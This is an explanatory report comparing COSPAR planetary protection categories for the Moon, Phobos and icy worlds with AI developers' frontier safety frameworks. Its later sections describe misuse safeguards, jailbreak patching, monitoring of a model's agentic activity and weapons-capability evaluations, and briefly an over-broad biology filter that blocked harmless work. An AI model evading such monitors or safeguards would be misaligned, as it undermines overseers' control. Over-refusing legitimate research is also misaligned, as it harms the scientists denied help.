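| --- | --- | --- |
| II | Flybys and orbiters | None |
| IIa | Landers away from the poles and shadowed regions | Volatile organic material, leftover propellant and exhaust products |
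| IIb | Landers in any permanently shadowed region, south of 79°S or north of 86°N | All organic materials over 1 kg, including those in other organisations' payloads |

Coustenis and colleagues list the coordinates of recent Moon landings. China's Chang'e-3, 4, 5 and 6 all landed between 46°S and 45°N, well inside the area for Category IIa. India's Chandrayaan-3 landed at 69.4°S, almost 10 degrees outside the polar zone, though news reports often described the site as the Moon's south pole. The American company Intuitive Machines landed its Odysseus spacecraft at 80.1°S, about 34 km inside the zone.

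Exhaust from a Category IIa lander can contaminate the ice that Category IIb is meant to protect. In 2020 Parvathy Prem and colleagues simulated a medium-sized lander touching down near 70°S. In the simulation, water vapour from its exhaust spread around the whole Moon, and they estimated that about a fifth of it would eventually freeze near the poles. COSPAR partly allows for this by requiring Category IIa teams to record what their engines release, but recording does not reduce the contamination, which will grow with the number of landings.

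Crewed landings fall under the same subcategories for now. A group within the Panel is working out what the policy should add for them, according to slides COSPAR (2025) presented to a National Academies committee that December.

### The tardigrades on Beresheet

An organic inventory is only useful if the team knows what is on its spacecraft. Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019 carrying a small archive of human knowledge from the American Arch Mission Foundation. That August, *Wired* reported that the archive also contained human DNA samples and several thousand dried tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long that can survive for years without water. The foundation's head, Nova Spivack, had added them late without telling SpaceIL.

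The tardigrades probably did no harm. They could not have revived without water, and experiments published in 2021 suggest that they did not survive the crash. Alejandra Traspas and Mark Burchell fired frozen tardigrades from a gas gun at sand, and none survived impacts above about 0.9 km/s. Beresheet hit the Moon at a similar speed, but its metal structure would have produced a much stronger shock than sand.

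The governments that approved the flight had assessed the spacecraft without knowing that it carried animals. Officials must supervise private missions, but they cannot check cargo that even the operator does not know about. On a Mars mission, similar undisclosed cargo could have put a lander far over its spore limit.

Declaring the tardigrades aboard Beresheet might not have changed the mission much. COSPAR does not forbid sending living things to the Moon, and the tardigrades weighed far less than the 1 kg threshold for the inventory. The 2021 rules still would not require a team to list them. Beresheet was heading for a plain at about 33°N, so today it would be in Category IIa, whose inventory covers volatile materials and engine exhaust.

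### Could Phobos carry life from Mars?

Asteroid impacts have thrown Martian rock onto Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons, which orbits only about 6,000 km above the planet. Nobody expects Phobos to have life of its own, but if the Martian rock contained living microbes, a sample from Phobos might bring them to Earth. COSPAR's policy had no rule for such samples, according to *Planetary Protection Classification of Sample Return Missions from the Martian Moons* (2019), a report by the National Academies and the European Science Foundation.

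The question became urgent because Japan was planning the Martian Moons eXploration mission (MMX), which would collect material from Phobos. Two teams studied the risk. Researchers in SterLim, a European project funded by ESA, exposed microbes, including the radiation-resistant bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*, to heat, high-speed impacts and radiation. JAXA's team relied more on computer simulations. *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return from Martian moons I* (Fujita, Kurosawa and colleagues, 2019) covers how microbes might leave Mars, and the second part (Kurosawa, Genda and colleagues, 2019) covers their fate on the moons.

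Both teams aimed to find out whether the chance of collecting an unsterilised particle was below 1 in a million. They followed the rock through the same steps but made different assumptions.

| Step | SterLim | JAXA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microbes in Martian soil | As many as in the Atacama Desert in Chile | Similar |
| Martian material reaching Phobos | 1.6 million kg | 50 million kg |
| Microbes surviving the blast off Mars | All | About 10% |
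| Microbes surviving the impact on Phobos | About 10% at speeds below 2 km/s | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Where the material ends up | Spread evenly | Partly buried in craters, partly scattered |
| Radiation on Phobos | Model based on the team's experiments | Similar model, averaged over the sampling depth |

These differences partly cancel out. In JAXA's simulations, about 30 times as much Martian material ends up on Phobos as in SterLim's, but far fewer microbes survive the journey. If the survival rates in the table are taken at face value, about 300 times as many living microbes reach Phobos under SterLim's assumptions as under JAXA's, before radiation starts to kill them.

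The joint committee of the National Academies and the European Science Foundation could not explain why the two estimates of the mass differed so much. It criticised the impact tests for covering only a small part of the possible range of speeds and angles. It also noted that the two studies were not fully independent, because JAXA's team had used SterLim's impact results to calibrate its own model. Finally, it criticised SterLim for irradiating frozen microbes on aluminium, because the surface of Phobos often warms above freezing and an unreactive material would have represented it better.

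### Why the age of a crater matters

Radiation on Phobos kills microbes steadily, so the most recent large impact on Mars contributes most of any survivors. The teams concentrated on Zunil, a crater about 10 km across and roughly a million years old. The committee used this formula for the fraction of buried microbes still alive after *t* years:

fraction alive = e^(−t / 108,000)

After a million years, about 1 in 10,000 would still be alive. If the impact had happened only 100,000 years ago, about 40% would be, roughly 4,000 times as many. Overlooking a single young crater could therefore lead to a large underestimate of how many survived the radiation.

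SterLim's team first recommended an unrestricted return. After more work on individual impacts, it switched to a restricted one because it could not be more than 99.9999% sure that scientists had found every large young crater on Mars. It was less worried about the smaller moon, Deimos, where it put the chance below 1 in a million. JAXA's team instead expected more microbes to survive the trip to Deimos than to Phobos, because Martian rock would hit Deimos more slowly.

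The committee thought it "highly unlikely" that such a crater had escaped detection, since an earlier search appeared to have found all the large craters younger than 20 million years. That judgement is reasonable, but it falls short of 99.9999% certainty. JAXA's team also could not say whether the chance was above or below 1 in a million, mainly because nobody knows how many microbes Martian soil contains, if any.

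### The comparison with meteorites

JAXA's team therefore compared the sample with the Martian rock that already falls to Earth, and the committee extended the comparison. The result does not depend on the number of microbes in Martian soil, because that number affects both sides equally.

| | A 100 g sample from Phobos | Meteorites from Zunil over the past million years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martian material | At most about 10 mg | About 100 million kg |
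| Microbes surviving the journey | About 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

Meteorites have brought about 10¹³ times as much Martian material to the Earth, and a microbe in them had about 10⁵ times the chance of arriving alive, because some rocks reached the Earth soon after the impact and avoided most of the radiation. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁸ times as many living microbes.

Most of those would have arrived long before there were people, so the committee also looked at recent deliveries. About 100 kg of Martian rock falls to Earth each year, or 5,000 kg in 50 years. Only about 1 in a billion of its microbes would still be alive after so long in space. Even so, meteorites would have delivered about 50 million times as many living microbes in the past 50 years as the Phobos sample would. The committee's figure is a billion times, apparently because it used a million years' worth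 of rock as the total for 50,000 years, but the error doesn't change the conclusion.

The committee recommended an unrestricted return for both moons. Besides the meteorites, it cited the sterilisation that both teams had found along the way, and drying, which neither team had counted. When the surface warms above freezing, drying kills even the toughest microbes within months.

Drying is the weakest of these reasons, because daily warming affects only about the top centimetre of soil and MMX will also drill deeper. The committee thought samples from 2–10 cm down would be safe without drying.

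The meteorite comparison is much stronger, but it has a gap. Rock needs less speed to reach Phobos than to escape towards the Earth, so Phobos may have collected gently ejected material that never becomes a meteorite. All known Martian meteorites are hard volcanic rock, and none is sedimentary, so fragile material might reach Phobos but not the Earth. But the margin is tens of millions, so this material would change the answer only if it carried vastly more living microbes than ordinary Martian rock.

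This reasoning does not apply to samples from Mars itself. The National Academies explain that a rover team picks the places most likely to hold signs of life and collects the rock gently, so no blast, impact or long exposure to radiation sterilises it first.

### The ruling on MMX

COSPAR accepted the recommendation. It assigned MMX's outbound flight to Category III, because the spacecraft will operate close to Mars, and its return to unrestricted Category V. The ruling covers only MMX. COSPAR's 2026 tables have no entry for the Martian moons, so any other mission there would need its own assessment.

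The classification also assumed limits on what MMX collects. A COSPAR slide gives examples of sampling plans that keep the chance of contamination below 1 in a million: up to 100 g from less than 5 cm deep, or less than 30 g from any depth. It also suggests avoiding recent craters. Another line on the slide gives the overall limit as 100 kg, which must be a mistake for 100 g. JAXA's *Mission Overview/Mission Flow* lists a goal of at least 10 g, which the team could meet within either limit.

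These plans seem to imply more certainty than JAXA's team claimed when it told the committee that it could not say whether the chance was above or below 1 in a million. The calculation still depends on an assumed number of microbes in Martian soil. The committee had asked for a formal method of tracking how such uncertainties build up from one model to the next, and this case shows why one is needed.

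MMX took off from Japan's Tanegashima Space Center on 20 October 2026, local time. ESA's *MMX lifts off to Mars’s moon Phobos* (2026) describes it as the first mission that will return to Earth from the Mars system. It is due at Mars in August 2027 and will land on Phobos no earlier than December 2028, as Smith (2026) reports in *JAXA’s MMX Enroute to Mars To Return Samples of Phobos*. One of the spacecraft's two samplers uses gas to collect loose material from the surface within seconds, and the other takes a core from deeper down. The capsule is due to land in Australia in 2031.

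The classification may not be final. *Mars* (2021), a review of research on the planet, notes that COSPAR strongly recommended another evaluation before samples from the moons return to Earth. By then scientists may know more about young craters on Mars or whether Mars has life. If the evaluation moved MMX into the restricted subclass, the team would probably have to abandon the sample.

### Icy worlds and the end of Category II*

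Several moons and dwarf planets have or may have liquid water beneath thick ice. Before 2026, COSPAR's policy named only two of them, Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, as Category III or IV targets, because their oceans seem fairly close to the surface.

Five other bodies were in "Category II*": Ganymede, Titan, Triton, Pluto and its moon Charon. The asterisk meant that a mission belonged in Category II only if its team could show that the mission had only a remote chance of contaminating water under the surface. Missions to these bodies therefore started in Category II, but their teams still had to prove that they belonged there. COSPAR now describes this arrangement as unclear and difficult to implement.

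A group within the Panel, led by the polar scientist Peter Doran, began work on a replacement in 2022. Under the 2026 policy, all flyby and orbiter missions to Icy Worlds start in Category III, and all landers start in Category IV. To move a mission down to Category II, its team must show a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach an environment warmer than −28 °C within the period of biological exploration. That period lasts 1,000 years from the start of the 21st century.

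The change is greatest for the 20 of COSPAR's 27 listed Icy Worlds that were previously in ordinary Category II, such as Jupiter's moon Callisto and the dwarf planet Eris. Missions to them now need an analysis to stay in that category.

For a flyby, this may take little work. In its simplest form, the analysis multiplies the chance that the spacecraft hits the body by the chance that wreckage then reaches somewhere warm enough in time. If the chance of an impact is already below 1 in 10,000, the team doesn't need to know anything about the ice. The team must also consider other bodies of interest nearby, so a mission to one of Jupiter's moons must allow for accidentally hitting another.

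### Why temperature replaced liquid water

The old rules for Europa and Enceladus were meant to keep Earth microbes out of liquid water. The 2026 policy uses temperature instead, because liquid water is a poor guide to where microbes can grow. Some brines stay liquid below −40 °C but are too salty for any known organism. But microbes on Earth live in relatively warm ice, so a body without an ocean might still have a habitable layer of slush.

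COSPAR uses the same −28 °C limit for special regions on Mars. Ice at that temperature is well above the limit for water activity, so only the temperature limit matters on an Icy World.

COSPAR disregards heat from the spacecraft unless it opens a path to warmer material below. A crash might melt a pool of water that soon refreezes, and COSPAR does not treat that as contamination.

A mission that fails the first test faces a second one, which applies the same probability threshold to living microbes instead of hardware. The team must show that the chance of a viable Earth organism reaching a warm enough environment within the period is below 1 in 10,000. The estimate can account for spacecraft cleaning and for microbes that die in space. Cleanliness makes no difference in the first test, so even a heavily contaminated spacecraft can be in Category II if the ice keeps it away from anything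 habitable. If the ice might not, the spacecraft stays in Category III or IV even when it is nearly sterile.

Both tests require numbers that nobody can measure directly. In 2012 the National Research Council advised against multiplying such uncertain probabilities for icy bodies and proposed a series of yes-or-no questions instead. COSPAR adopted the 1,000-year period that the Council had discussed but kept the probabilities. The first test still improves on the Viking-era calculation, because it leaves out the probability of growth and focuses on the movement of ice, which geologists can model.

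### Ganymede, Titan, Ceres and Europa

**Ganymede**, Jupiter's largest moon, is an example of how a team can pass the first test. ESA's JUICE spacecraft, launched in April 2023, will orbit the moon and eventually crash there. Because its chance of reaching the surface is close to 1, passing the test depends on how long the wreckage would take to reach warmer ice.

In a 2013 study for JUICE, cited by COSPAR, Olivier Grasset and colleagues found that transport to ice warmer than −28 °C would take at least 7,000 years for a range of impact conditions. That is at least seven times the whole period of biological exploration, part of which will already have passed when JUICE arrives, so the Ganymede part of the mission qualifies for Category II.

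A minimum of 7,000 years implies a chance below 1 in 10,000 only if the chance that the model is wrong by a factor of about seven is also below 1 in 10,000. Ganymede's ocean is about three times the size of Europa's, but there is no clear sign that it connects to the surface, which is encouraging. Still, it is hard to be that confident about the interior of a moon that no spacecraft has yet orbited.

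Wreckage that takes 7,000 years to reach warm ice may still contaminate Ganymede. COSPAR accepts this risk because it assumes 1,000 years is long enough for scientists to study these worlds first.

**Titan**, Saturn's largest moon, is the destination of NASA's Dragonfly, a rotorcraft due to launch in 2028 and arrive in 2034. It will land at several sites on a surface at about −179 °C. Reviewers working for NASA asked for a fuller analysis of whether microbes could travel from the landing area to Titan's ocean. Dragonfly's team considered several ways material might sink and concluded that microbes had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the ocean, so the mission is in Category II.

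According to COSPAR's slides, any connection between Titan's ocean and its surface may run only one way. The slides also put the ocean's temperature at about −100 °C. At that temperature it would be far too cold for Earth life, and no transport model would be needed to rule out contamination. But other estimates are much warmer, so the team is sensible not to base its case on that figure.

**Ceres**, the largest body in the asteroid belt, is a borderline case because parts of its surface may not be mostly ice. COSPAR includes it because most scientists think its outer layer as a whole is more than half ice by volume. There is also evidence of liquid at depth and of surface activity that may be continuing. COSPAR calls including Ceres a conservative choice, since some of the material may be too dry for microbes.

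NASA's Dawn spacecraft ran out of fuel in 2018 in an orbit around Ceres that NASA had chosen to last at least 20 years, and probably more than 50. That was enough when Ceres was in ordinary Category II. Under the new default, the team for a new orbiter would have to look ahead almost 1,000 years, or show that wreckage on the surface would stay cold.

Ceres is also one of the more plausible Icy Worlds for a sample return. In 2024 Doran's group recommended that all samples from Icy Worlds be restricted. The final policy is more lenient and applies the same six questions used for asteroids and comets. A sample from Ceres might still need containment, because Ceres has had liquid water and scientists have not identified any meteorites from it.

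**Europa** is the body least likely to leave Categories III and IV. Its ice may contain pockets of water near the surface, and telescope observations have suggested that plumes of water escape into space. Wreckage from a spacecraft might not have to travel far to reach these pockets, if they exist. COSPAR therefore thinks it would be very difficult to show that a mission's chance of contaminating Europa's liquid water is below 1 in 10,000, and expects spacecraft sent there to need cleaning and monitoring for microbes that could survive the trip.

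NASA launched Europa Clipper in October 2024, under the older rules. The spacecraft will fly past Europa dozens of times. If it were left drifting near Jupiter afterwards, it might eventually hit Europa, so NASA plans to crash it into Ganymede.

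## AI safety levels compared with mission categories and biosafety levels (2023–2026)

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy introduced AI safety levels (ASLs), which were modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels and meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies.

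### What the first AI safety levels meant

| Level | Models it covered in 2023 | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | None in particular |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little more help to an attacker than a search engine | Ordinary security, and training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act autonomously | Much stronger security, and no release if expert testers can still get catastrophic help from the model |
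| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

A model moved up a level when it reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to test its models at least every three months, and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a model reached a threshold before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

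ASL-2 and ASL-3 each had a security standard and a deployment standard. The security standard protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's restrictions. The deployment standard was meant to stop people from misusing the model through Anthropic's products.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the ASL-3 safeguards it was planning in October 2024. To prevent misuse, it would vet customers who needed fewer restrictions and use separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen requests and answers in real time. It would follow this with slower, more thorough monitoring, and would quickly fix new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. To prevent theft, it would require more than one person to approve access to the model's weights and plant fake weights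 to catch intruders.

These safeguards mainly deal with people who want to do harm, whereas biosafety levels mainly prevent accidents. Laboratory workers have a reason to follow biosafety rules because the rules protect them, but a user who wants a weapon will look for a way around an AI model's safeguards. An AI safeguard can therefore stop working when someone discovers a new way around it, even if the model has not changed.

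In Anthropic's 2023 policy, an AI safety level (ASL) described both how dangerous a model was and which safeguards it needed. Biosafety uses separate scales for these, with risk groups for microbes and biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic made a similar separation in October 2024, using capability thresholds to describe the danger and ASLs to describe only the safeguards.

### Why the fixed levels loosened

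Anthropic gradually abandoned the idea of sequential safety levels. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

Anthropic's latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is effective from 8 July. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe safeguards it already has, and promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more capable future models, it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that small groups of users will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

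This resembles WHO's 2020 decision to replace biosafety levels with measures chosen by risk assessment. Both approaches have the drawback that an argument about risk is harder to inspect than a list of required measures. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic now promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over competitors with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

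Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that pauses alone may only let less careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. That is fair, but any company could use this argument at any time. COSPAR has a similar problem, since one dirty lander could contaminate Mars for everyone, but it doesn't excuse a team from cleaning its spacecraft just because another country might not.

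OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 with four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has only High and Critical. OpenAI defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

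OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through other policies. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, or even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the new version "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

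Google DeepMind has instead added a level to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework, first published in May 2024, sets Critical Capability Levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these require the company to assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant but before it is critical. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

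| Company | Version in force in December 2026 | What happened to the levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | Kept for current safeguards, dropped for future ones |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | Reduced from four to two |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (April 2026) | Kept, with an earlier level added |

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, so the current version may soon be replaced. It does not seem to have published a replacement.

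### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. Gentic.news notes that the company was uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold for these safeguards. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

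In one test, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, raised the average to 42%, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

The trial had only about eight to ten people in each group. Anthropic gave margins of 13 percentage points around both the 25% and the 63%, so at the extremes the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6. A person who can describe a laboratory procedure in a written plan may also fail to carry it out. The result was therefore good evidence that the model helped, but it only weakly indicated how close anyone would get to causing a catastrophe. Given this evidence, it was sensible to apply the safeguards without waiting for proof.

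Anthropic had planned the safeguards seven months earlier, so it could act quickly. But eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with privileged access. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing uncomfortably resembles that of Curiosity's change of category shortly before launch.

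OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. In February 2025 it had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June it said they were approaching the High threshold. In July it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI argued against waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards must be.

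Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous. Both applied the rule COSPAR uses for samples from Mars, where doubt is enough to require containment. Restricting a safe model by mistake would have done fairly little harm, because most chatbot users never ask about pathogens.

### Astra and the first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for its then-unreleased model Astra. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High.

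The evidence was only a few days old. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The announcement also cited a security incident that involved the AI platform Hugging Face but not Astra.

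OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, and 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card reports a model's test results and its developer's safeguards.

This case supports both sides of the argument about tiers. OpenAI had described the danger years in advance, and it accepted real delays when the description seemed to fit. But it had not prepared most of the safeguards. Version 2 of the framework requires protection during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI began defining much of that protection after the model existed. A laboratory would be in the same position if it discovered it was growing a BSL-4 virus and then started designing a BSL-4 laboratory.

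### Could a model replace a weapons expert?

Anthropic's policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and its 2026 system cards focus on the higher one. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers helping people with basic training make known weapons. The higher, CB-2, covers replacing the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19.

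| Model | Date | CB-1 | CB-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as met | Not met |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Met | Not met, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Safeguards still in place | Not met |

For Mythos 5.2, teams of experts spent 16 hours on difficult research problems with the model's help. One scenario was about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other was about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

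- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. In the other, 14 of 16 thought so.
- No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new an idea was.

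Sixteen hours is about two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made these teams more than seven times as fast. Anthropic's decision therefore depends heavily on the low feasibility scores and the model's poor judgement. The decision is rather like COSPAR's six-question test for returned samples, in which a single well-supported "yes" makes containment unnecessary. But an asteroid sterilised by heat stays sterile, whereas a human expert on the team could supply the judgement a model lacks, and the next model might have better judgement.

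Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2. He objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed its mind, and he doubts that the method will detect in advance that a model will cross the threshold. This is a serious weakness compared with planetary protection, where a Mars team knows its spore limit before counting and cannot change it after seeing the count.

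In its review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR criticises the dependence on tests with human participants. According to MCNAIR, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, two Mythos releases before the latest one. Trials with experts are slow and expensive, and Anthropic had released three Mythos models in about five months. However, automated tests measure judgement, the ability in question, poorly.

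According to gentic.news, the measurement gap biases results towards "not crossed". One reason to expect this bias is that a model can fail a test because the testers used the model badly, but it is unlikely to pass a difficult test by accident. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Gentic.news proposes intermediate warning levels, so that incomplete evidence leads to more caution. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are a step in that direction.

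Anthropic partly makes up for the uncertainty by adding safeguards that the classification does not require. Gentic.news notes that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapons risk when it released Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, but only approved organisations can use Mythos.

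### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Developers worry that faster research could bring all the other dangers before anyone is prepared. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets it, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

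Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, the overall improvement is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. Anthropic has to compare the actual rate with the fastest long period of progress it saw before AI contributed much to research, then estimate how much of the difference is due to AI.

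In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

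The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's later estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project.

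On 9 November, Anthropic stated in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a share-sale filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about a trend. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision.

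A classification based on expectation is closer to COSPAR's approach than to the rest of AI practice, because it can be made before the danger exists. It is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development activity, and better tests of the models' behaviour and safeguards, but it does not oblige the company to stop. However, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

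### The three schemes side by side

Anthropic openly borrowed from biosafety levels when it designed its AI safety levels, but published comparisons between AI safety levels and COSPAR's mission categories are hard to find. The table shows the main differences between the three schemes.

| | Planetary protection | Biosafety levels | AI company frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What receives a tier | A mission, from its target and activity | Laboratory work, from the microbe and the procedure | A model's capabilities, then the safeguards for each way of using it |
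| Who decides | Mission teams and agencies, with review by COSPAR's Panel | The laboratory's director, often with a committee | The developer |
| When | Before launch | Before the work starts | During training or shortly before release |
| Main evidence | Observations of the target and studies of Earth microbes | Known disease and past infections | Tests on the finished or nearly finished model |
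| When evidence is missing | Containment for returned samples, and lighter rules for most asteroids | BSL-2 for most unknown hospital samples | Varies between thresholds and companies |
| Can the tier go down? | Yes, with new evidence or analysis | Yes, with specific information | Yes, if the developer decides so |

All three schemes have moved away from assigning a single tier to the hazard itself. The clearest example in AI is the split between Fable and Mythos. This is an improvement on the 2023 policy, under which each model had a single level.

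A mission team learns its category while the spacecraft is still being designed. An AI developer usually learns how capable a model is after training it, and by then its own staff may be using it. A new model is therefore more like a sample that has already arrived from Mars than a mission awaiting launch. People have to contain it while they find out whether it is dangerous. COSPAR requires the laboratory to be secure before the sample arrives, but OpenAI was still moving Astra's workloads into secure environments 11 days after it announced that the model might be Critical.

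Developers can forecast some of a model's abilities from earlier models before it is finished. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra changed within days, which shows the limits of such forecasts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

No fully independent body makes every decision in any of the three schemes. COSPAR and the American health agencies wrote standards for many institutions to share, whereas an AI company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and sells the product.

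Anthropic's 2024 policy put the burden of proof on its own staff, who had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. COSPAR's default for Icy Worlds is similar. Under Anthropic's policy, Claude Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards.

The CB-2 decisions are less cautious. Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 but still classified it as below the threshold. A practical reason for the difference is that treating a model as CB-1 means blocking a fairly narrow set of requests, while stronger protection against new weapons can interfere with ordinary biology. But a mistake at CB-2 also does more harm, so this interference alone does not justify a weaker default. A consistent rule would let a developer choose less disruptive safeguards under uncertainty, as long as it still recorded the threshold as "not ruled out".

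New evidence about a hazard can lower a planetary protection category or a biosafety level. AI developers have mostly changed the safeguards or the definitions of the levels, and have seldom concluded that a model was less capable than they thought.

In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It wanted to stop blocking harmless work, but kept its restrictions on dual-use fields such as virology. The change probably corrected an overly broad filter without making the model much less safe, since a filter that mostly blocks legitimate scientists does little for safety. Outsiders can't be sure of this without knowing how many dangerous requests get through.

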